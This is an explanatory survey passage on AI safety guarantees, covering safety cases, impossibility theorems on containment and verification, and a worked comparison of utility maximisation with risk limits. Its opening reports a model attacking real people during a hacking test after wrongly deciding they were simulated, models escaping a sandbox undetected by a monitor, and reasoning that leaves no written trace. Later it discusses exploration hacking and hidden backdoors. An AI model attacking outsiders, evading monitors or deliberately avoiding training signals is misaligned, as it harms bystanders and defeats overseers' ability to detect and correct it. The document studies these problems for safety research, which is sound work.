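A security incident at AISI in July 2026 counts against relying on ordinary testing even for a model that also suspects tests during real use. Such a model might behave equally well in both settings, which would make the testing informative. But during a test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that others depend on, against real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation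 in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. So a model's belief that it is in a test can make it more dangerous, and its stated belief may not be the reason for what it does.

Developers could instead watch the system in use and stop it when it misbehaves. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's announcement, found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. In one test, researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without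 raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网.

The 45% figure describes a deliberately difficult case for the monitor. Mythos 5.2 had its safeguards switched off, and the figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it still refused to try. Monitors caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful. But monitors that read a model's reasoning face a separate problem. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the previous best was about six minutes. A model that can do this may also be able to recognise a test without leaving a written sign.

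### Safety cases

Tests can't establish a very low probability, so safety engineers combine them with other evidence in a *safety case*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Developers of aircraft and nuclear plants already write safety cases.

A safety case might start with the claim that a system has less than a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year of use. Developers divide this claim into smaller ones until they can support each with direct evidence. *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends dividing an AI system into subsystems, such as an agent together with the classifier that monitors it. Developers argue that each subsystem is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome on its own, and then that the subsystems are unlikely to cause one together.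 The second step is easy to neglect, but two programs that are harmless on their own can do damage together, for example if one writes code and the other runs it.

A safety case depends on its premises being true. If it needs four premises and each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false may be as high as 20%. The argument would then no longer give a reason to expect safety, although a disaster would not necessarily follow. An argument can support a limit of one in a billion on its own only if its premises are almost certain.

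### An argument from honesty to low risk

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show how a claim about alignment could support a claim about risk. Their imaginary system does research inside an AI company, and the danger is that it sabotages the work, for instance by reporting false results. Its developers train it through debates. One AI supports an answer with smaller claims, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be true. Human judgements of the smallest questions determine the rewards, which are meant to make honesty the winning strategy. The argument has four steps:

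1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. When they play that well, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps this fraction below ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first three steps are about the system's honesty, and the last uses that honesty to derive a bound on outcomes. The last step requires a *low-stakes* setting, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. In the sketch, the agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

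Suppose ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause and k is the delay before retraining corrects the system. The setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. If the training objective is also perfect, the total loss relative to an aligned system over T decisions grows at most in proportion to ρk√T. Going from 10,000 decisions to a million then multiplies the limit on total loss by ten and divides the limit on average loss per decision by ten. But if one decision could kill everyone, ρ is as large as everything at stake, so the result guarantees nothing.

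A low error rate isn't enough to keep the stakes low. With ε at 1%, a system that gives 10,000 answers may get 100 wrong. These errors matter little if they are scattered, but they could all fall in one project, such as the design of a monitor for the company's next model. Resetting the data centre doesn't help once the developers have put a sabotaged monitor into use.

The earlier steps have gaps too. A model might deliberately avoid strategies that training would reward, so that training never reinforces them. Nobody yet has a robust way to rule out this behaviour, called *exploration hacking*. A dishonest debater might also make an argument whose flaw neither side could find in a reasonable time. The sketch relies on a new form of debate to prevent this, and it also needs human judgements to be reliable enough. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues say that nobody can yet make a strong argument of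 this kind. They suggest combining such an argument with independent evidence, such as tests of behaviour and studies of a model's internal workings, which would help a good deal if the evidence really were independent.

### Hazards that nobody listed

Before writing a safety case, engineers normally carry out a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. Austin Long, a doctoral student in safety research at the University of York, doubts that this approach carries over to advanced AI. According to *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026), engineers first draw a boundary between the system and its environment, then specify the conditions in which it will operate. They usually consider its intended use and leave out deliberate attacks. Long argues that anyone who tries this on a highly capable AI immediately runs into the unsolved scientific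 problems studied in "agent foundations", the basic theory of what agents are and how they reason.

The boundary, for example, is hard to draw. If engineers draw it too tightly, they miss risks they are responsible for, and if they draw it too widely, they must answer for things they can't control. For an aircraft's autopilot, they can draw it around the computer and the controls it moves. An agent that can write programs, rent servers and persuade people to help it has no such natural boundary. Operating conditions are just as hard to specify. AISI meant Mythos 5 to work on the evaluation task, but the model attacked people outside it.

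Listing the hazards of a capable agent is also difficult. An engineer can go through an autopilot's functions and ask what happens if each one fails, acts late or acts too strongly. A capable agent can cause harm even when every component works correctly, by carrying out a plan that no analyst thought of.

Safety engineers have a partial answer to this, because long before modern AI, complex systems were causing accidents in which no component had broken. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed a method that starts from the losses people want to prevent and works backwards. For each command a controller can give, analysts ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time or continue it for too long. They don't have to guess why the controller would do any of these things, so they treat an agent's secret plan and a software bug the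 same way.

This works well if the agent has few possible commands, such as opening or closing a valve. It doesn't work for an agent that can type anything into a computer, because almost any text could be dangerous in some situation. The engineers would then advise giving the agent fewer powers, or claiming safety only for a narrower use. This is sound, but it conflicts with the reason companies build general-purpose agents. Ziosi and colleagues add that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, particularly for systems whose abilities depend on their prompts and tools.

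Some AI researchers go further and doubt that safety engineering is the right model. In their view, it mostly manages complexity, while the worst AI risks come from a system that works against its makers. Engineers can reply that a safety case is a form of argument, not a theory of accidents, so it can include claims about a hostile system as easily as claims about a faulty pump. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, likewise propose rethinking the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI rather than abandoning them. Engineers also expect to revise a safety case throughout a system's life, as Long notes, so evidence that a model recognises tests should lead them to reopen any case that relied on those tests.

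Safety cases have failed before, even with ordinary machinery. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's recently completed safety case had missed the danger. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that people had treated the safety case as a formality because they already assumed the Nimrod was safe. He recommended renaming such documents "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for reasons a system might be dangerous.

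## Impossibility results and how far they reach

Unlike a safety case, which concerns one system, several theorems concern every possible system, and some people who cite them conclude that nobody can guarantee the safety of an advanced AI. The best known is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 and which Landry uses in his argument for substrate-needs convergence. A property of programs is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that for any non-trivial property of what programs compute, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property. Ever taking a forbidden action is one such property.

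The theorem covers only properties of behaviour, which two programs must share if they respond identically to every input. Outcome bounds are properties of behaviour, and so is goal alignment as Berdoz and Wattenhofer define it, because they define it by the actions an agent takes. Alignment as Christiano defines it may not be, because two AIs could behave identically from different motives.

### Containing a superintelligence

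Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply similar reasoning to AI. They start from the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved that no program can answer this correctly in every case. If one could, somebody could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop, and then does the opposite.

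Now suppose a checker could decide whether any program will harm humans. Take any program T and any input I, and build a new program that does two things:

1. It runs T on I, cut off from the outside world.
2. It then carries out an action that harms humans.

The new program reaches the second step only if T halts, so it is harmful exactly when T halts. A perfect harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

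To extend this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can simulate any program, that its input can be as complex as the state of the world, and that at least one of its possible operations harms people. They call a superintelligence "containable" only if some control strategy stops it when it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. Because of the second condition, a gatekeeper that blocks everything doesn't count as containment, even though it prevents all harm.

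The result still holds if we accept some risk. The new program harms people with probability 1 if T halts and 0 if it doesn't, so deciding whether the probability is below 1% is just as impossible. The result no longer holds if we set a time limit. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that a checker can always decide whether a program obeys a rule during its first n steps, but that any checker that is always right must run for about n steps on some programs. An outcome bound with a finite horizon is therefore decidable in principle, and the obstacle is computing time.

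### Judging every program or building one

The philosophers Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program behaves like a calculator, yet engineers build reliable calculators. Engineers only need to write one program that they can show is correct. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), likewise argues that the result doesn't rule out practical work on safety.

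Alfonseca and colleagues concede that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They think it can't help with a superintelligence, because a superintelligence would be written in a language that can express any computation and would take the state of the world as its input. The language is a weak reason, because programmers write ordinary software in such languages too, and Claude has proved security properties of 123 ordinary software libraries. Even a program that can simulate every other program may be easy to verify, because if it discards the results of its simulations, they can't cause a harmful output. The halting problem matters only when a harmful action depends on the outcome of an arbitrary computation. The input is a more serious problem, but it is the familiar difficulty of modelling the world and has little to do with computability.

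Pérez-Acle examines what a gatekeeper can do if it accepts only evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Suppose the rule is that a program must never open a certain safe. Seeing a program open the safe proves a violation, but no method can prove compliance for every program that follows the rule. One of his example programs searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. This program follows the rule only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved.

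A gatekeeper that demands proof would refuse to run this program, with little loss to anyone. Pérez-Acle concludes that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none it must refuse, rather than a verdict on every program. In his simulations of 2.2 million random programs, the undecidable cases arose from deliberate construction rather than by chance. An AI trying to get past a gatekeeper might construct such cases, but a gatekeeper that demands proof would refuse them.

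*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) states that no general procedure for certifying highly capable AI can be infallible, complete and tractable at once. An infallible procedure never passes an unsafe system, a complete one never fails a safe system, and a tractable one finishes in a reasonable time. Guaranteed Safe AI gives up completeness, so some safe systems will fail certification.

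Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give an argument meant to apply to particular systems. They say that no intelligent agent can be certain in advance of the result of its own deliberation. If a simple algorithm could predict that an agent's actions would be safe, the agent could run it on itself and gain that certainty, so they conclude that no such algorithm exists. But an agent can know that its decision will fall within some limits without knowing the decision. For example, a chess program that provably makes only legal moves can verify that its next move will be legal before calculating which move to make.

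They accept that this argument allows probabilistic predictions, but doubt those too, because of a theorem that the best controller of a system must contain a model of it. A controller for an AI might then be as complex and dangerous as the AI. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, note that the theorem covers only optimal controllers, and a good enough controller need not be optimal.

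### Systems that always halt

Developers can also avoid undecidability by building systems that always stop, as proposed in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025). A neural network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of computation on each input, so it always stops. If the input has L bits, alignment is decidable because someone could in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs and check every output, though nobody could finish the check for inputs of realistic size.

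A filter takes much less work because nobody has to analyse the network. A *judge function* checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default, so the complete system satisfies the judge on every input. But developers first have to write the judge, which means stating exactly what counts as acceptable. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that this is the main practical difficulty.

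The halting problem returns for agents, because they call a language model in a loop that may never end. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. They also propose a utility function R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a time penalty that eventually exceeds any possible reward. The counter seems safer, because the penalty stops the agent only if the agent pursues that utility function, which is the kind of thing an alignment proof is supposed to establish.

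Melo and colleagues say that halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't guarantee it. Halting also restricts only the program, not its effects. QACI's AI, for example, halts after one action, which Leake expects to launch a second AI. Requiring an AI to halt therefore answers the undecidability objection for both goal alignment and outcome bounds, but developers still have to supply the computation for the check and write the specification.

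### Is checking too expensive?

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that checking is hopelessly expensive and that safe systems are almost impossible to find. The argument rests on four assumptions:

1. The system is flexible enough to produce any pattern of yes and no answers on a large set of inputs.
2. A safe system must be safe on every possible input, not just on average.
3. A larger alignment error never means a lower risk of catastrophe.
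4. As systems become more capable, the error that society will tolerate approaches zero.

Yao's first main result is that verifying perfect safety is *coNP-complete*. A problem is in the class coNP if every "no" answer has a proof that is quick to check. Here, the proof is a single input on which the system does harm. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other in the class. To show this, Yao takes a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and builds a policy that acts safely on the inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on the rest. The policy is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is always true, and deciding whether that is the case is known to be coNP-complete.

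This proof is sound for perfect safety, and it also applies to goal alignment if alignment means giving an acceptable answer to every input. Großmann cites a related 2026 result by Agarwal, which shows that checking alignment over all inputs is NP-hard for simple feed-forward networks. Großmann adds that restricted systems need not be hard to verify. Both results are about the worst case, which developers may avoid by designing systems to be easy to verify, as Omohundro recommends.

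Worst-case hardness of this kind depends on whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. If P equaled NP, verification would be quick too. Most researchers expect that the two are not equal, but the question is still open.

Yao also depicts the computation needed for verification as growing exponentially with capability, which coNP-completeness doesn't imply. Researchers used to derive exponential lower bounds on running time from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) describes how OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis that month with a machine-checked proof, so lower bounds that assumed it are no longer supported. Verification may still be far too slow, because an algorithm that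 takes 2 to the power √n steps runs in less than exponential time but still needs about 10³⁰ steps when n is 10,000.

Allowing a small tolerance for error limits the result much more. A formula that isn't always true might fail on only one of its 2ᵐ inputs, so Yao's proof covers only tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ. This threshold falls as m grows. It is already below one in a billion at m = 30 and is about 8 × 10⁻³¹ at m = 100. Yao concludes that a tolerance of one in a billion is intractable for any sufficiently complex system, but this gets the direction wrong, because the proof stops covering that tolerance once the system is complex enough.

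Above the threshold, developers can still test random inputs, and the 3/n bound on the failure rate holds for any m. A probabilistic guarantee therefore avoids this impossibility result, as long as the inputs in real use resemble those in the tests. Yao's best reply is that a capable AI will search for the rare inputs that cause failures. That is a good reason for worst-case analysis when an agent is looking for errors in a guardrail, but a weaker one when nobody is choosing inputs to cause failures.

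Another of Yao's theorems is supposed to show that no alignment method can reliably remove a hidden backdoor, or even make one practical to detect. But the backdoor in the proof causes a catastrophe on about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would have about a 99.9% chance of revealing it. A backdoor triggered only by one secret password would be a much better example.

Goal alignment can also have probabilistic guarantees. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) studies how many proxy objectives from a family a system must learn from before it also does well on the others. Each proxy has its own examples and acceptable level of error. Any such guarantee depends on how well the family represents the real goal.

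### What "measure zero" means

Yao's other main result is that the set of robustly safe versions of a neural network has *measure zero*. A network's behaviour depends on numbers called weights, so each version is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. A set has measure zero if it takes up no volume in that space, just as a line takes up no area on a sheet of paper. A point chosen at random has probability zero of landing in such a set.

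Yao's proof doesn't work. It gives every network a safety margin that changes continuously with the weights, and counts a network as safe if its margin is at least ε. Yao then argues that an arbitrarily small change in the weights can always make a safe network unsafe. But if a network's margin is 0.3 and ε is 0.2, every sufficiently small change leaves the margin above 0.2. The networks around it are therefore also safe, and together they take up some volume.

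Yao's own experiment also suggests that the set of safe policies does not have measure zero when some risk is allowed. Of 50,000 random policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the safety limit of 0.01. If the set had measure zero, there would almost certainly have been none. Yao tries to extend the measure-zero result from perfect safety to every tolerance, but the proof assumes that any policy that meets a loose limit also meets a stricter one.

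Perfect safety might still have measure zero on some definitions. Nobody could then find a perfectly safe network by choosing weights at random, but training doesn't choose them at random. It could move towards a set of measure zero, as a ball rolls towards the lowest point of a bowl. Yao has a separate theorem that training almost never reaches the safe set, but it assumes as axioms that the set is extremely thin and that training paths miss such sets.

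Developers can also build a property into the design. In an example from Melo and colleagues, a final step squeezes a network's output to between 0 and 1. Every choice of weights then respects those limits, so the set of weights with the property is the entire space. And if the error rate changes continuously with the weights, then for any δ above zero, all networks close enough to a perfectly safe one have an error rate below δ, which is all an outcome bound requires. The measure-zero claim is therefore an objection to requiring perfect goals or perfect outcomes.

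### Is anything less than complete safety enough?

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Roman Yampolskiy (2022) argues that the best we can hope for is safer AI, never AI that is 100% safe, and that this is not enough when humanity's existence is at stake. For existential risks, he writes, "there is no such thing as partial safety". He accepts that people can fully verify a program that plays noughts and crosses, but he is concerned about a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, which we may have only one chance to get right.

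The usual answer is that every accepted safety standard tolerates some risk, including those for airliners and nuclear plants. Yampolskiy could reply that a plane crash doesn't end humanity. But Compton's limit of about three in a million was for the risk of igniting the atmosphere, which would have killed everyone.

A standard of zero risk also gives no guidance, because no option meets it. Humanity could die out from natural causes even if nobody ever built an advanced AI, so a rule against any chance of extinction also forbids choosing not to build one. Picking the option with the lowest chance of extinction means comparing degrees of safety, which contradicts the claim that partial safety doesn't exist.

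Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, accepts many of the same impossibility results but draws a different practical conclusion. Haider argues that because perfect containment is unattainable, developers should accept a small error rate and spend their resources on detecting and correcting unexpected behaviour, but doesn't specify how small the rate should be. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reasonably ask that any probabilistic method come with a provable margin of error.

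Yampolskiy's demand does contain a sound warning that small risks add up over repeated decisions. Yao calculates that if an AI makes 1,000 decisions a second and one in a billion is catastrophic, there will be about 31 catastrophes a year. Keeping the total risk over a century to one in a million would require an error rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ per decision. These figures are a reason to define δ over the whole horizon and set it very low, but they don't require it to be zero.

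Yampolskiy separately objects that goal alignment doesn't provide both safety and control. If people stay in control, they may give harmful orders, and if the AI decides what is best for them, they have lost control. A lower error rate doesn't resolve this, because the objection is about who should decide.

### The Specification Trap

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, a paper whose first version appeared in December 2025, traces the weakness of alignment methods to fixing values once and for all. The argument combines three ideas:

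1. Facts about what people choose don't settle what they ought to choose, as David Hume argued.
2. Values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, as Isaiah Berlin argued, so no single utility function can represent them.
3. A powerful AI changes the world so much that the concepts in its specification no longer fit.

To illustrate the third, suppose developers train an assistant to obtain its users' consent. The assistant becomes so close to the users that they agree to things they would otherwise have refused. Their agreement meets the developers' definition of consent, but it may not be consent in the sense that mattered.

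Each problem has a partial remedy that depends on an assumption contradicting another of the three ideas. More data about people's choices would help with the first problem if those choices reflected consistent values. Pursuing several objectives at once would help with the second if the objectives kept their meaning. Spizzirri attributes the trap to *closure*, the moment when a specification stops updating from the process it governs. Regular retraining only "replaces one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot". An autonomous system should be able to revise its goal and its concepts through constant contact with people. A fixed specification is often good enough for a narrow tool that people monitor.

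Spizzirri's claim that no fixed method will escape all three problems is a prediction, not an impossibility theorem. Spizzirri calls it "an empirical wager" and allows that some unknown fixed method might succeed. The evidence so far can't settle it. Spizzirri cites experiments in which models with tools and more autonomy misbehaved more than expected from standard evaluations. But by Spizzirri's account, all the main current methods produce closed systems, so there is no open system to compare them with, and the misbehaviour could have other causes.

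It is also unclear whether software can be fully open. A program that revises its concepts needs a rule for revising them. If that rule is fixed, the system is closed at a higher level, and if the program can revise the rule too, it needs another rule for doing so. Spizzirri uses this kind of regress to argue against specifying how to resolve conflicts between values, but the argument applies equally to an open specification.

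The remark about snapshots understates what regular updates can achieve. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person who keeps replacing the robot's proxy can steer it to the best possible state, even though each proxy is fixed until she replaces it. The model assumes that she has a stable utility function, which Spizzirri would deny. Still, Spizzirri grants that frequent updates can keep the mismatch tolerable, but expects the most capable systems to exploit it faster than people can correct it. The disagreement is therefore partly about how quickly systems exploit the mismatch and how quickly people correct it, which researchers could measure.

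The trap threatens goal alignment far more than outcome bounds. People who rank liberty and equality differently can agree that a billion deaths would be a disaster, and the meaning of "death" is less likely to change than that of "consent". Bounds on vaguer harms, such as manipulation, are more vulnerable to it. A 99% chance of meeting a specification is worth little if the specification is wrong. The third idea also applies to every outcome bound, because the world model goes out of date as the AI changes the world. Dalrymple and colleagues partly address this by proposing guarantees that last for a fixed term and then need renewal.

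A fixed definition of the bad event also protects an outcome bound, because a system that could revise its own concept of harm might adopt one under which a disaster didn't count as harm. Spizzirri acknowledges that open values could drift or be manipulated, and that verifying them would be at least as hard as verifying a fixed specification.

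## One example judged by each definition

Suppose a government asks an AI system to plan a programme for cooling the climate. The system finds three plans and must choose one. Everyone assigns a utility of 1 to humanity flourishing, 0.6 to life going on as it is today, 0.1 to people barely surviving, and 0 to extinction. The probabilities of these outcomes under each plan are exactly right and cover the whole programme.

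| Plan | Outcome if people survive | Chance of extinction | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Flourishing | 3% | 0.97 |
| B | Status quo | 1 in 10,000 | 0.59994 |
| C | Bare survival | 1 in a million | 0.0999999 |

A system that maximises expected utility picks A, which has the highest expected utility by a wide margin. A limit of 1 in 1,000 on the chance of extinction rules out A and allows B and C. A limit of 1 in 100,000 allows only C. A limit alone doesn't rank the plans it allows, so a system under the 1 in 1,000 limit could choose C and still comply. If it maximises expected utility among the allowed plans, it picks B.

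Soares's limit of 50% would allow all three plans, and Compton's limit of three in a million would allow only C. The looser of Russell's limits, one in 100 million per year, would allow C only if its risk were spread over at least a century.

### When high expected utility limits the risk

If utility lies between 0 and 1 and extinction has a utility of 0, the outcomes in which people survive contribute at most 1 each to the average, and extinction contributes nothing. So

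E[U] ≤ 1 × P(survival) + 0 × P(extinction) = 1 − P(extinction),

and therefore P(extinction) ≤ 1 − E[U].

Under these conditions a goal guarantee implies an outcome bound, provided the expectation is taken over what would really happen. But the bound is often very loose. For A the bound is 3%, which is exact because survival under A always has utility 1. For B it is 40%, far above the true risk of 0.01%, because the formula treats every shortfall from perfect utility as a possible extinction.

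Proving a limit of 1 in 1,000 this way would require a plan to have an expected utility of at least 0.999. Dalrymple and colleagues count bounded reward functions as a special case of safety specifications, so a verifier could check that condition. The verifier would reject all three plans, including the two that meet the limit.

Maximising expected utility doesn't guarantee a low risk of extinction, because the best available policy may still be dangerous. If V* is the highest expected utility that any policy can achieve, a maximiser's extinction risk is at most 1 − V*, and a policy within ε of the best has a risk of at most 1 − V* + ε. In Berdoz and Wattenhofer's example, the tolerance ε was a tenth of the whole range of welfare, so even if a perfect policy existed, a policy within that tolerance could have a 10% chance of causing extinction.

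Conversely, an outcome bound guarantees very little utility. If every outcome in which people survive is worth at least m, a limit of δ on the probability of extinction implies that E[U] ≥ m(1 − δ). Here m is 0.1, so a plan that meets the 1 in 1,000 limit might have an expected utility of only 0.0999.

### Choosing a weight or a limit

The system picks A because of the number 0.6. Someone who values the status quo at 0.6 on this scale would accept a 40% chance of extinction in return for a 60% chance of flourishing. Most people would presumably refuse that gamble, so perhaps extinction should have a lower value than 0. Call it x. Then the maximiser prefers B to A when

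0.59994 + 0.0001x > 0.97 + 0.03x,

which is true when x is below about −12.4. Below about −5,050 it switches again, to C.

A designer can therefore get B by setting x to −100 or by setting a limit of 1 in 1,000. Both choices are judgements about how much risk of extinction a better world is worth, even though the first looks like a measurement of how bad extinction is and the second like an engineering tolerance.

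Only the relative distances between utilities affect the choice. Putting extinction at −12.4 is equivalent to leaving it at 0 and raising the status quo from 0.6 to 0.97. On the new scale, the formula limits B's risk to 3% instead of 40%, so a high expected utility guarantees a lower risk when extinction is weighted more heavily.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) shows how much the shape of the utility function can matter. He considers an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly chance of extinction. He sets the utility of death to 0 and matches each utility function to the same estimate of what a year of life is worth today. If utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and carries a one in three chance of extinction. With a standard function that has an upper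 limit, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the best choice under either function is not to start the AI.

### Where a weight can't replace a limit

Another plan, D, has a 1.5% chance of extinction and an outcome worth 0.75 if people survive. Under a limit of 2%, D is the best allowed plan, with an expected utility of 0.739. But a maximiser would never choose D, because every value of x is above −15.4, which makes A better than D, or below −9.3, which makes B better than D.

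*Position* (2025), a paper that recommends constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, makes the general point that some constrained solutions cannot be reached with any fixed weighted sum. Checking whether this is true of a particular problem would require solving the constrained problem first. Designers can also penalise only the risk above the limit, but according to *CSPO* (2026), a smooth penalty of this kind typically reproduces the limit exactly only as its weight tends to infinity. A tiny excess adds almost nothing to the penalty, so the system has a reason to exceed the limit slightly.

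With the original three plans and a limit of 1 in 1,000, a system that may choose between plans at random can do better than always choosing B. If it chooses A with a probability of 3% and B otherwise, the total risk is just under 1 in 1,000 and expected utility rises from 0.600 to 0.611. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that the best policy under a limit may have to randomise, and that a single weighted reward doesn't reproduce it. At x ≈ −12.4, for instance, the maximiser is indifferent between A and B, so it ranks always choosing A equally with the 3% lottery.

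The same post concedes that random decisions are hard to defend to the people they affect. This one would be especially hard to defend because, if the draw selected A, the government would knowingly start a programme with a 3% chance of killing everyone, and its justification would be that the risk had been acceptable before the draw.

The designer can prevent this by applying the limit to the plan the system carries out, using the latest evidence, but this can give the system a reason to avoid evidence. Suppose a new plan brings flourishing with a 1 in 2,000 chance of extinction. It meets the limit and has an expected utility of 0.9995. A free study has a 10% chance of raising the estimated risk to 1 in 250, and otherwise lowers it to 1 in 9,000. If the estimate rises, the plan exceeds the limit and the system must fall back on B. The system's expected utility is therefore about 0.960 if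 it reads the study, which is lower than if it doesn't.

An ordinary maximiser never loses by receiving free information. *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gives an example in which a probability limit makes the value of information negative, and perfect information is worth even less than a sample. *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (Nau) gives another numerical example. The designer could apply the limit to the average over both possible results instead of to each one, but the system could then see the bad result and go ahead anyway, at four times the permitted risk. A definition that combines a goal with a limit has to state which of these rules it uses.

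It also has to state what counts as one decision. A single programme like B passes a limit of 1 in 1,000, and ten independent ones together stay within it, but eleven exceed it. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) shows that any such threshold can permit each of two acts while forbidding the pair. Applying the limit to the whole horizon settles how to count, but whether a programme may go ahead then depends on how much of the permitted risk earlier programmes have used. Huemer's alternatives are worse for this purpose, because forbidding any chance of extinction rules out all three plans, and forbidding only plans certain to cause extinction allows all three.

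*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) describes a related complaint from critics of absolute moral rules. If some benefit justifies a small risk, a larger benefit should apparently justify a larger risk. Under a fixed limit, however, Plan A stays forbidden no matter how good flourishing turns out to be.

### The same plans under the other proposals

In an assistance game, the system is uncertain how much the person values the status quo. Suppose it thinks 0.6 and 0.99 are equally likely. If it acts without asking, it picks A, which is worth 0.97. If it asks and she answers truthfully, it picks A when her value is 0.6 and B when it is 0.99, which is worth 0.98 on average, so it asks. But if she values the status quo at 0.6, it still chooses A, with its 3% risk. A goal based on reflection gives the same answer unless reflection changes her values. If, on reflection, she valued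 extinction at −20, the system should choose B.

Suppose human planners would choose A one time in a thousand and B otherwise. With q = 0.01 and the same utilities, a quantilizer picks A 10% of the time. Its extinction risk is about 0.31%, which is below its guaranteed maximum of 1.3% but about three times the limit of 1 in 1,000.

Outcome bounds also give different results when the probabilities are uncertain. If engineers know only that B's risk is between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 500, Guaranteed Safe AI uses the worst case and rejects B. B's 1 in 10,000 could also be an average over two theories. One is 99% likely to be true, and under it B is harmless. The other is 1% likely, and under it B has a 1% chance of causing extinction. A Bayesian guardrail that uses the average allows B, but one that uses the highest estimate blocks it.

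Ellen's definition would reject A if people flourished only inside sealed cities, and it could accept C however miserable bare survival was.

| Proposal | What people must specify | Assumption about the world | Guarantee | Horizon | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed utility function | The value of every outcome | The probabilities are accurate | Highest expected utility | As long as the utility function covers | A capable system exploits an omission |
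| Assistance game | How behaviour reveals preferences | People behave as the model expects | Highest expected reward for the person | All steps, with later ones discounted | The model of the person is wrong |
| Goal based on reflection | Whose reflection counts, and how it proceeds | Reflection reaches an answer that the AI can predict | None on outcomes | No fixed limit | Nobody can check the AI's guess |
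| Quantilizer | A base distribution and q | The base has a low expected harm | Expected harm at most 1/q times the base's | One choice | Risk builds up over many choices |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | World model, specification and acceptable result | The model covers every relevant effect | Proof relative to the model | Stated in the specification | The model or specification omits something |
| Bayesian bound | Harm, priors and threshold | The true theory has a large enough prior | Limit on the chance of harm, with stated confidence | One action | The theories omit the truth, or caution blocks everything |
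| Survivable range | The conditions humans need, and δ | Someone can model AI's effects on the Earth | None without a separate proof | Hundreds of years or more | Misery passes, and nobody can confirm the risk |
| Numerical risk limit | The harm, δ and acceptable evidence | Tests resemble real use | Only as strong as the evidence | Usually an hour or a year | The system behaves differently in tests |

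### A learned goal under a hard limit

Several of these proposals supply different parts of one problem:

maximise E[U] subject to P(B happens within T) ≤ δ.

An assistance game could supply U, the survivable range could define B, a regulator could set δ, and a verifier or Bayesian guardrail could check that the limit is met. This combination seems the most promising, because a mistake in the learned goal could then deprive people of a good outcome without also allowing a large risk of extinction. QACI, however, doesn't fit with a quantilizer based on ordinary human behaviour, because Leake expects QACI's single action to launch a second AI, which such a quantilizer would hardly ever do.

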